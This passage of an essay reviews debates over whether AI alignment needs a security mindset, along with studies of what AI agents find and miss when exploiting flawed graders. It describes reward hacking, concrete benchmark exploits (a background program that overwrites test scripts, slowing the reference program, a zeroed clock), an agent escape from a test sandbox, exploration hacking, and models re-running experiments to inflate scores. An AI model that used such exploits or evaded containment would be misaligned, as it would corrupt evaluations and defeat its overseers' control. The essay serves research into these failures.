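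Gray accepted that training is neutral in this sense. But developers choose the data and decide what training rewards, and he thought most choices that produced a capable AI would produce a misaligned one. He concluded that developers need the security mindset while they are making these choices, before there is any adversary. Pope thought developers had already made enormous progress on choosing well, mostly by starting from large pretrained models. He cited research in which more pretraining made the language model RoBERTa more likely to learn a linguistic rule from limited examples instead of a superficial shortcut.

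Pope also argued that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values, and he imagined a parenting book on how to provably ensure that they have exactly the goals you intend. Gray, who shared a house with three small children, responded with the example of childproofing, though he admitted that it isn't really about values. Childproofing does show that people can treat a home as a security problem without treating the child as an enemy.

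Yudkowsky's own reply was brief. He asked Pope to identify his strongest point, and wished Pope had responded to an item from the written list in *AGI Ruin* instead of to an unscripted podcast for a lay audience.

Pope's argument is most convincing about the start of training, when the model has no aims. But training continues after a model has become capable, and a model that had acquired aims by then could try to influence the rest of its training through its behaviour. Pope considered this possibility but thought the arguments for it relied on bad analogies with evolution and doubtful claims about gradient descent. He also saw few ways for such a model to affect the process. If he was wrong, the model could become an adversary during training while its developers still believed it was harmless.

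### What counts as a break

Security experts earn their reputations by breaking things, and Yudkowsky wanted alignment researchers to do the same. Pope objected that security gets clearer feedback. An attacker who reads a secret message has broken the cipher, but alignment researchers rarely agree on what a new result means.

Pope's example was a proposal Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and posture, and more intelligent machines would then receive reward when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but he didn't think this objection refuted it. The objection assumes that a trained agent tries to maximise whatever its reward function measures. Pope thought that reward instead strengthens the kinds of thinking that led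 to reward during training, so the result would depend on what the agent was thinking and doing when it received reward. Nick Hay's criticism of AIXI did not have this weakness, because AIXI maximises reward by definition.

Some commenters on LessWrong went further and accused alignment researchers of misunderstanding security culture. In their account, security professionals don't believe in a vulnerability until somebody demonstrates it. Few people worried about Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, because the demonstrations were slow and hard to carry out. Meltdown, a flaw in processors, alarmed the industry because it came with a working program that could read another application's passwords.

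Others replied that it is reasonable to demand a demonstration from somebody who claims that a program has a particular flaw, but less reasonable to demand one from somebody who doubts that a program has no serious flaws, because so many people have claimed that and been wrong. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, presumes that attackers could exploit at least some crashes that show signs of corrupted memory, even before anybody has written the exploit. The critics answered that Mozilla can do this because security researchers have turned tens of thousands of similar bugs into working attacks, and that nobody had such a record for AI. One defender pointed out that cryptographers held a conference on resisting quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored 15.

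Not everyone with a background in security insists on the analogy. A security professional who drew lessons for AI in *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* still called alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and could imagine people solving it before they solve software security.

By late 2026 the hacked benchmarks and the escape of OpenAI's agents had begun to provide such a record. It supports the view that developers should take Mozilla's attitude towards loopholes in graders and containers, and presume that a capable model can exploit them. It is much less direct evidence that models acquire lasting aims opposed to their developers, a claim that Christiano and Pope found speculative.

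### Agents that try to fool their own evaluator

Alex Turner, who shared much of Pope's outlook, focused on how an AI is designed. In two essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he considered an AI in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, for example by estimating how many diamonds each plan would produce. Turner argued that if designers succeed in making the actor care only about high ratings, they have built an AI that looks for plans that fool the grader, not one that wants diamonds.

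He illustrated this with a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. At first he would act the same either way. But if he cared about her judgement, he might notice as he learned more about her that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates time spent near the gym surprisingly highly. If he then became superintelligent, he could look for an argument or a string of symbols that made his model of her give the highest possible rating. If he cared about the work itself, he would have no reason to look for one.

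A statistical effect called the optimiser's curse makes this worse as the search grows. Every rating contains some error, and whoever picks the highest-rated plan tends to pick one with a large error in its favour. If all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-rated of three plans will be overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, the highest-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9. That growth is slow, and a person choosing among three research projects can tolerate the error. Turner was worried about graders whose errors have no such limit, because some possible plan may manipulate the grader into giving it an enormous score.

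Turner starts from the planning rule. He was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and he urged researchers to give up on designs that need one, rather than add more graders or make the grader smarter. He cited Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle in support. Arbital's analogy for an AI that searches for ways to outwit its designers is a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast, and Turner thought an actor and grader working against each other were just as wasteful.

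Turner's argument also counts against Christiano's proposal for an AI that does what its overseer would approve of, at least when the AI can choose from a wide range of actions. On that design, Turner was closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to avoid a harmful search. Designers can align the AI well enough in some domain that they wouldn't mind if its search succeeded, or they can keep it from searching that domain at all. Turner's hard-working boy is an attempt at alignment, and Turner's advice not to consider every possible plan is a way of limiting the search.

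Turner and Yudkowsky disagree about how accurate an AI's values have to be. Turner thinks of values as influences on decisions that become active in particular situations, and he doesn't think they have to be right in every situation. He imagined a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a certain holiday home. If the man knows this about himself and starts out somewhere else, he can stay away and try to change. Turner expected a reflective AI to similarly avoid situations that would corrupt its values. Yudkowsky expected advanced agents to maximise over a rich space of options, in which case any mistake in their values could determine the result.

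Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that agents built to please a grader have this problem but asked why Turner's alternative was safer. The mother might accidentally produce a boy who values challenges that require hard work, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. Developers who tried to make an AI value diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later cover the universe in clear quartz. Turner replied that an AI that values diamonds may come across a mistake by accident but wants to avoid mistakes, while an AI that values ratings searches for them.

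In response, another commenter pointed out that the AI decides what counts as a mistake, so something its programmers would call an exploit might seem to the AI like a clever new idea. The quartz-maker isn't trying to fool anybody, and it is succeeding by its own standards. Turner's advice removes one reason for an AI to search for flaws in people's safeguards, but developers still have to give the AI roughly the right values, and they may not be able to tell whether they have.

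### Useful now and insecure later

In a related argument in 2019, Shah held that engineers build useful things by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately, so a better understanding of AI should generally lead to systems that do what people want. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* answered that this works for bridges because a bridge doesn't search for its own weak points. An AI that isn't quite right might search for its weak points, hide them from its engineers and wait until it was free to use them all. A method could therefore work well for years and then fail when the system became more intelligent.

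The post gives Google as a milder example. Google's staff began as experts in computer networks but had to become experts in security as people learned to game its search rankings. A developer who patches a flaw and then relaxes is assuming that nothing more capable than people will look for similar flaws. The post cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as an example of this attitude. He had written that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way to correct an AI's objective when it misbehaved in some unforeseen way.

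Better monitoring doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose prison guards put inmates to work in several office blocks and start watching block 17. They can reward good work there and punish anyone who digs a tunnel, so the prison gets more useful labour. But inmates who want to escape can dig in block 18 instead. Developers can already inspect every number inside a neural network, but they don't understand what most of the numbers do. Harmful reasoning could move to the parts they understand least.

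The prison, like a sealed box, contains people who already want to get out. Shah thought developers might never have to guard a system that wants to escape. People might coordinate to avoid building such systems, or powerful AIs might turn out not to have explicit goals. AI might also make people more capable, as the internet did, so that no system was ever far ahead of them. Or researchers might solve alignment for a small increase in intelligence, use the resulting AI to help design a slightly more capable successor, and so on. He also mentioned, without much enthusiasm, that simple patches might be enough.

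Shah still wanted something close to the care that security experts take. Suppose developers rely on a detector to catch an AI that is starting to turn against them. At first, no powerful adversary is working against the detector, but if it fails by chance, the AI it missed may become one and make the failure hard to correct. The detector must therefore fail very rarely, which is demanding but easier to achieve than security against a superintelligence. Shah said that his whole argument assumed gradual progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

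Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't want to defend against a superintelligence either. Arbital calls that kind of security unobtainable. Unlike Shah, Yudkowsky thought it was very hard to avoid building an adversary by accident, so he wanted methods that would still work if an AI's abilities suddenly grew. Shah agreed that such methods would be better if they took no extra time or effort, but he expected them to take considerably more of both and didn't know whether people had them to spare.

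Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had given a version of the security argument that doesn't require malice. A program may have a dozen flaws that never matter in normal use until an attacker combines them. An AI that searches a very large space of plans can reach equally strange combinations, because the plans that score highest on a goal are often extreme. Designers can make a system work along the paths they imagine, but it also has to work along all the others. Shah found this explanation helpful. He hoped that AIs would first fail along those other paths without causing a catastrophe, so that people would start to think about them.

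The escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 was a failure of that sort. It looks more like the search for loopholes that Soares describes than a plot against the developers. But OpenAI had let the testing continue after earlier warnings, so people may not learn from a small failure before the next one.

### Where the sides part

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Their central claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". *IABIED Book Review* sets this claim against the main counterarguments. Because the claim also covers careful developers and designs with no obvious flaw, it commits Yudkowsky and Soares to something close to the assumption that Christiano had called speculative, that ordinary training carried far enough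 produces an AI whose aims conflict with human survival. Another review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), argues that the book's conclusion depends on questions nobody has yet settled.

Much of the argument is still about evolution. Christiano has called natural selection a weak analogy for training, because developers can deliberately shape what they train, and he prefers to compare training to animal breeding. If people bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks those humans would quite likely be both across the range of present human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest of them kept supervising the breeding carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. One critic told the book's defenders that this claim, if true, would be a huge blow to their case, since the book has a whole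 chapter against it.

Pope has a different objection to the analogy. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how the brain learns, but each person then learns values afresh from experience. He compares the genome to the code that runs a training process, not to the trained model. People came to love ice cream because eating it activated their reward circuits, so he concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions. Gray asked whether this amounted to telling developers to use the true reward function, which nobody knows how to write down. Pope had already granted that it wouldn't be easy, but he considered it a problem for existing methods and not a reason to abandon them.

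Some defenders of the book put less weight on what is possible and more on what developers will do. In a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, one of them agreed that people could carefully train a system to remain somewhat reliable in unfamiliar situations, but doubted that they would. He wanted any plan for human-level AI to include a clear and fairly simple goal, training in many environments, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, most of which Pope could accept.

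Outside this debate, people who write about AI security often treat accidents and attacks as separate problems. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them, and that attackers can construct inputs to get the results they want. Neither problem requires an AI that opposes its developers, and developers have to deal with both regardless of who is right about superintelligence.

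Yudkowsky, Christiano, Pope, Turner and Shah all want to avoid creating a hostile AI, and none of them proposes to rely on outwitting one. They disagree about whether training tends to produce an optimiser opposed to its designers, and when it would. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce one by the time an AI is superintelligent, possibly after a jump in ability too fast for anyone to correct. Pope thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce one if developers are careful about what they reward. Turner expects trouble from agents whose goal is to please an evaluator, and thinks designers can build other kinds. Christiano and Shah take the danger seriously but expect progress gradual enough for people to study weaker systems first. If they are right about the timing, developers can learn which failures are likely before they have to defend against an AI more capable than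 themselves, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, developers will need to have defences ready before they have seen such an AI.

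## Why a superhuman agent might still miss what people see

Under the planning rule, designers assume that an AI trying to get round a safeguard will find any method that people can identify. As a forecast, this may overstate how well even a superhuman agent searches. An agent could be better than people at almost everything and still overlook something that one person notices.

### A proof that a superintelligence makes no predictable errors

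According to the short proof posted under Arbital's page on efficiency, this can't happen, because a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors and would correct any it foresaw. The proof works only if "better" means at least as good in every case. If it means making fewer mistakes overall, the superintelligence can still make some mistakes that people catch.

Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The person would be right on about four of the five questions that the AI gets wrong. Google Maps plans routes better than most drivers, but a reader of the same page guessed that when one of its suggestions seems stupid, it really is stupid 40 percent of the time.

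The person in this example can correct the AI only if he knows which four answers to change. Sometimes people can know this. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) sorted cases into groups whose members look so alike to a whole class of algorithms that none of them can predict much about the differences within a group. If a doctor's judgement still tracks the outcomes within a group, she is using something the algorithms miss. Doctors did not beat the algorithms on average at spotting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. But their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30 percent of the patients, and the researchers could identify those patients beforehand.

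*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) shows mathematically that an expert can have information that an algorithm lacks, even when the algorithm is much more accurate. The doctors may have had such information, since they can examine a patient and the algorithms were given only the X-ray. An AI with access to everything the doctor sees might not have that disadvantage. These results therefore show that being better on average doesn't imply being better every time, but they don't show that a superintelligence would make errors people can predict.

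The proof is also about predictions, whereas the planning rule is about strategies. An agent can correct its estimates once it learns that they run 10 percent too high. But if it learns that its searches miss the best plan one time in 20, it still doesn't know which plan it missed. It can only search longer, which takes time it may prefer to spend on something else.

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* predicts that people probably wouldn't recognise a superintelligence's mistakes, and warns that it might kill everyone by accident. One commenter pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, and that errors of this kind don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. Another expected mistakes to almost disappear above some extreme level of intelligence. A critic of the planning rule's assumption has to explain why a very capable agent would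 miss something easy.

### Searches that leave options out

One explanation is that no agent has time to examine every option. It can sample a few and judge the rest by them, or it can drop whole groups that look unpromising. Either way, it may skip an option that a person would have noticed.

Game-playing programs make this easy to see. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the simplest kind of search gives every line of play equal attention, however unpromising it looks. This approach, with many refinements, worked well for chess but not for Go, so programmers turned to sampling. A standard sampling method, UCT, repeatedly picks the move a with the highest value of

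Q(a) + c √(log n / n(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far after move a, n is the number of times the program has visited the position, and n(a) is the number of times it has tried a there. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has tried less often. When the program reaches a new position, it typically plays the rest of the game with random moves and uses the result to update its averages.

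Suppose a tempting move loses only if the opponent replies with three exact moves in a row. With 30 legal moves at each turn, random play that starts with the right reply will find the other two about once in 900 tries. Until the program has sampled that sequence often enough, it will overrate the move. A person who checks each of the opponent's threats may see the trap immediately.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, tested how much this matters. They gave a UCT program a good way of evaluating chess positions and let it run for 50,000 iterations. It played only about as well as a program that considered every move and every reply but looked no further. Yet when neither program had any knowledge of chess, UCT scored 94 percent against a full search four levels deep. They suggest that sampling does poorly in chess because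 the game is full of traps. In 26 of the 50 grandmaster games they analysed, they found at least one position where a shallow search and a deep one gave significantly different values for the best move.

More computing power helps less than one might expect. In artificial games that Ramanujan and his co-authors designed, the time UCT needed to find a winning strategy grew exponentially with the depth of the strategy's critical moves. If each extra level multiplied the work by 30, a thousand times as much computing power would add only about two levels. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes games in which such programs make worse decisions when they search further ahead.

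The sampler missed traps that another program could detect, which is weaker evidence that it would miss what people can see. Chess programs have also long been better than every human player. The holes that engineers notice also tend to be shallow, like the software team's open test files. An agent would miss those if it had learned that checking permissions rarely helps and had stopped checking them.

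### Strategies that training never reinforces

Training may also cause an agent to overlook a strategy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the kinds of attempt that earn reward become more likely. If the reward is all or nothing, a strategy that the model never tries can't earn any, so training can't reinforce it.

Suppose each attempt uses the strategy with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts uses it is

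1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the model will need 1/p attempts on average. If p is one in a million, 100,000 attempts will find the strategy about 10 percent of the time. Ten million attempts will find it almost surely, with about one chance in 22,000 of missing it. Developers who watch only 10,000 test runs have a 99 percent chance of never seeing the strategy. If people then use the model ten million times, it will almost certainly turn up.

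Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, demonstrated the effect with a line from a film. They rewarded models only for producing the exact line. One model never produced it in 10,000 samples, and still never did after reinforcement learning. A second model produced it 3.5 percent of the time before training and 99.9 percent of the time after. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) develops the underlying theory that later training can build only on answers the original model already gives with some reasonable probability.

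The limit is much weaker when a model can earn partial credit. A third model began at about 0.5 percent and reached only 10 percent under the all-or-nothing reward, but it reached nearly 50 percent when Clay and colleagues rewarded it for coming close. The difference was larger on a competition mathematics problem, where a model that started at 4 percent reached 10 percent when only the right answer counted and 92 percent when it also earned credit for correct intermediate steps.

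The software team may be unintentionally giving its agent partial credit for cheating. If the agent is rewarded for each test it passes, altering a single test increases its reward, and training can lead it from there to altering them all. If only a perfect score is rewarded, the agent gains nothing from cheating unless it deals with every failing test in the same attempt.

Training can also make a strategy harder to find than it was at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, 2026) constructed a case in which a model begins with at least a one-in-six chance of giving the best response. As a basic training method improves the model's average reward, the probability of the best response falls almost to zero because merely good responses become more likely. In the same way, an agent that earns reward for honest repairs might gradually stop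 trying anything else. But several widely used kinds of training keep the model close to a reference version of itself, and Huang and colleagues proved that these avoid the collapse if developers regularly update that version.

A model may also search less hard than it can. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) uses the term in its title for cases where an agent does this strategically to influence its own training.

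### Strange intelligence

An agent can't choose a strategy that it has no way of thinking about. As Arbital points out, a bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and see how to build a stronger dam with honeycomb. To escape by turning its memory accesses into phone signals, an AI would have to connect facts about memory, radio, phones and the internet. If it didn't know that phones connect to the internet, it wouldn't see the point of sending the signals, however well it understood its own hardware.

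In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) say they think people should expect gaps like this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An agent can be good with some of the many possible goals and environments and bad with others, so they see no principled way to rank all agents on one scale. AI systems differ from humans in structure and history, so their abilities form a strange pattern compared with the familiar human one, with superhuman insight alongside errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same subject.

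One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that usually labels pictures correctly gets it wrong. The program may be responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, but nobody takes these as proof that humans lack intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that "even the most capable systems will sometimes fail in seemingly obvious tasks". They think an AI that beats people at virtually everything is much less likely than one with a mixture of great strengths and odd weaknesses.

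If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there may never be a real system that predicts every one of its own errors better than people can, which the short proof requires. But somebody has to search for the altered pictures that fool a program, whereas the software team found its open test files by accident and has no reason to think an AI would miss them. An AI could also lack some of the human strengths that Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention, such as manual dexterity, and still find a loophole in a computer system with little trouble.

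Their account of intelligence also implies that one silly failure is weak evidence about what else an AI can do. An engineer who watches the agent fail at a simple task may therefore be wrong to feel reassured that it isn't clever enough to find the test files.

### More copies and more attempts

Defenders of the planning rule can answer that an AI gets many chances, since developers can run thousands of copies of a model and each copy can try again after it fails. The sampling calculation may also understate the danger, because it treats attempts as independent, with the same odds each time. An agent that keeps notes and works through the options it hasn't tried could find in a few dozen attempts what blind sampling would find in a million.

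Retries don't help if all the copies have the same blind spot. Let b be the chance that every copy lacks the concept it needs, and let p be each attempt's chance of success if they don't lack it. The chance that n attempts find the strategy is then

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The chance of finding the strategy never exceeds 1 − b, where b is the chance of a shared blind spot, however large the number of attempts n becomes. If b is 30 percent, the limit is 70 percent. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds when there is no shared blind spot, is 10 percent, then ten attempts find the strategy about 46 percent of the time and a hundred find it almost 70 percent of the time.

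The chance that all the copies have a blind spot depends greatly on whether they share the 30 percent risk or each face it separately. If each of ten copies had an independent 30 percent chance of a blind spot, all ten would have one only about six times in a million.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the same limit in a more general form. If all the models in a group are wrong on the same questions, and those questions make up a share β of the total, no method of voting or choosing among the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or about 5 percent. That was more than twice the share he would have predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. With only 17 such problems the estimate is rough, and newer models may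 do better.

Switching to different models may therefore help less than it seems. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities they could not look up. The random errors of copies of one model were almost uncorrelated, so averaging many answers would largely cancel them. But on a given question, each model also tended to err in a particular direction, and other models tended to share it. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme questions.

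*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make more similar errors, so as models improve, they may have fewer blind spots but share more of those that remain. In all these studies, models answered questions rather than looked for exploits, so the results don't show how often models would overlook the same exploit.

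A shared blind spot may not protect anyone for long. The next model may not have it, or one copy may learn what the others don't know and tell them, as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment shared their discoveries. If the software team sees a 30 percent chance of a shared blind spot, it's also accepting a 70 percent chance that enough attempts will find the hole.

### Exploits that people have written down

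People have already published many of the strategies they can identify. A language model's training text may include security reports, discussions of hacked benchmarks and advice on how to stop programs from cheating on tests. An agent with web access can also look up published strategies that its training left out. So if people can identify an exploit, the AI may already have read about it.

The experiment with the film line shows how much reading can matter. Clay and colleagues took another copy of the model that had never produced the line and, before reinforcement learning, trained it on a set of quotations, a fifth of which were the line. This copy produced the line 43 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 100 percent. The original model had made no progress under the same reward. One web page among billions would have a far smaller effect, but a popular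 exploit may appear on thousands of pages, and an agent that finds one of them in a search can read it just before acting.

Published answers can also make models look better at finding things than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports signs that models had already seen the outcomes of some questions they were supposed to forecast, so its main check used only 414 of the 568 questions. The difference between finding an answer and recalling it matters much more to someone measuring a model's ability than to the software team, whose scores will be corrupted whether its agent invented the exploit or copied it.

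People keep an advantage where they know something that nobody has written down. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that if people have information missing from an algorithm's training data, even a very sophisticated algorithm may be unable to replace their judgement. The permissions on the software team's folder are one example. But the trick of editing the tests is publicly known, and an agent that knows it can check the folder itself. The team could even reveal the weakness by describing it in a project file that the agent reads.

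### Missing one hole among several

The dominance claim may still hold even if the agent misses the open test files, because the agent may have another strategy that serves it at least as well. Suppose ten holes would each give it a perfect score, and it has a 50 percent chance of overlooking each one. If these chances are independent, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of overlooking all ten.

The result changes if the holes are related. If all ten depend on file permissions, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of never thinking about permissions, it will miss all ten half the time. A blind spot therefore helps the team most when it covers every hole that would work equally well for the agent, and the team is unlikely to know whether it does.

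## What tests show AI systems find and miss

Hardly anyone has set out to test whether AI systems find every strategy that people find, but several experiments give partial evidence. If a model misses a strategy that people know about, that counts against the inclusion claim, but it counts against the dominance claim only if the model also finds no other strategy that works as well for it.

### Known exploits that models missed

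*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a fairly direct test of whether AI systems find the strategies humans can find. EleutherAI assembled about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of flawed checking program, each open to a different exploit. One of the easiest exploits is to put a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker works out the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can swap those inputs for ones with known answers. Each problem's description contains a clue, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

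The researchers used Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, 2025 models that anyone can download and that are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. In reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. In one training run, the gap between the flawed checker's scores and a sound checker's scores grew one-fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts at the task whose bugs the weak tests missed.

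The researchers then trained models directly on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen used them in fewer than 5 percent. The training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

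The 35 percent figure counts against inclusion for these models, since people had designed every exploit. It is little evidence about dominance, because a model that can write a correct program earns full marks without cheating. The difference between Qwen's two results also shows that a model's record can understate its ability. A team that watched Qwen work without asking it to look for exploits might conclude that it could find hardly any, although it could find about a third of them when asked.

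### What no successes in 49 attempts can mean

In hacker-fixer experiments by Zhong and colleagues, attackers who had no access to the test code missed a strategy that attackers with access found. KernelBench scores a submitted program's speed by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's, so an attacker can raise the score by slowing the reference. On one task, attackers who could read the test code searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do useless work before each timed run. The checker then reported that the submission was 93,862 times as fast as the reference.

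These attackers used the trick twice. In 49 attempts without access to the test code, no attacker found it, although one could in principle have worked it out from the formula for the speedup. This tests inclusion only indirectly, because AI agents, not people, discovered the trick. But the attackers without the code did miss a trick that people can easily understand.

The 49 failures don't show that the trick is out of reach. If each attempt has probability p of finding it, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 49 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁹. That chance stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 5.9 percent:

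(1 − 0.059)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05

So the result is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a success rate of nearly 6 percent per attempt. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 99.8 percent chance of finding the trick. The result is also compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, at which that chance would be only about 10 percent, or with a rate of zero.

To be 95 percent confident that 100 further attempts would have at most a 5 percent chance of finding the trick, a team would need to see about 5,840 failures in a row. That result would apply only to the same model with the same tools and prompt.

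Failing to think of slowing down the reference program also doesn't rule out dominance, because an attacker may do just as well with another strategy. An agent that replaces the checker's clock with one that always reads zero gets an infinite reported speedup, which is better than 93,862. On another KernelBench task with the same checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76 percent of its attacks without hints.

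### Attacks with and without published hints

Comparing attacks that follow a published exploit with attacks that don't gives some idea of how much human discoveries add to what a model finds by itself. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison before patching the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attacker | Success with hints | Success without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 76% |
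| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 61% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |

On KernelBench, the hints made both models less successful. Each hint limited the model to one of 15 documented exploits, and some of these probably worked worse than what the model would have chosen itself. The figures with hints are averages over all 15, so we can't tell from them whether the best documented exploit would have worked better than the models' own ideas.

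The Terminal Bench results are worse for the dominance claim, because people knew a strategy that worked much better than the ones Gemini found without hints. People had discovered all eight exploits described in those hints, and no agent was known to have used them outside the experiment. Gemini's success rate with them ranged from 17 to 87 percent. The most successful exploit leaves a program running in the background, which waits for the test script to appear and replaces it with a line that records a pass. Given this hint, Gemini succeeded on 87 percent of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 39 percent without any hint.

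Gemini succeeded at least once in three unaided attempts on 56 percent of the tasks. If every attempt had an independent 39 percent chance, the figure would have been about 78 percent, so some tasks were evidently much harder for Gemini than others. Most of the tasks did have a hole, though, since the background program worked on so many. An AI judge classed 10 percent of the attacks that passed as honest solutions, so a few of the successes may not have been exploits.

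AI attackers can stop finding exploits while some still remain. In one version of the patching loop, the attackers couldn't read the test code and the fixers couldn't share repairs. The attackers, all copies of the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, ran out of exploits within two rounds. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the patched checker with published hints, 52 percent of its attacks still worked. A developer who relied on the Flash attackers to judge whether the checker was safe would have missed published exploits.

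### Research that models did not rediscover

People also find strategies that don't involve cheating, and a model might miss those too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

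On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. At equal running times it achieved only 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. People had found a strategy that scored better than anything either model produced, which counts against both inclusion and dominance. But the test covered only one invention, which Epoch AI chose after people had shown that it worked, and it did not measure how often a human team with the same resources would have found that invention.

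Both models did find a way to make their results look better, which was to repeat nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes give a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In the transcripts, both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. This is a problem for a safety plan because the models missed the useful human method but found a shortcut that corrupted the measurement.

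Newer models probably knew about SDPO from their training data but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments produced poor results. An AI that knows about a strategy, such as an exploit, may still fail to carry it out.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a related test based on two unpublished research papers. Agents worked on the papers' central questions for six days, with thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also ran agents without internet access in a contest to train a model as quickly as possible. None invented a fundamentally new method, although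 Fable 5 did much better than weaker models by choosing and running its experiments well. These studies tested research ability, and none involved getting round a safeguard.

### Discoveries that surprised people

People tend to remember and report an AI's surprising successes, so there is plenty of evidence of them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers working with them. The scientists involved recounted 16 of the cases for the first time, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The collection focuses on surprises that arose while researchers were studying something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of bad behaviour.

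In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", which places a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from childhood to make this move only on the third or fourth line. According to David Silver, who was there for DeepMind, some players thought the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and strong players now use the idea.

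Another comes from poker. In 2017 the program Libratus beat champion players with unusually large bets that were not then part of expert play.

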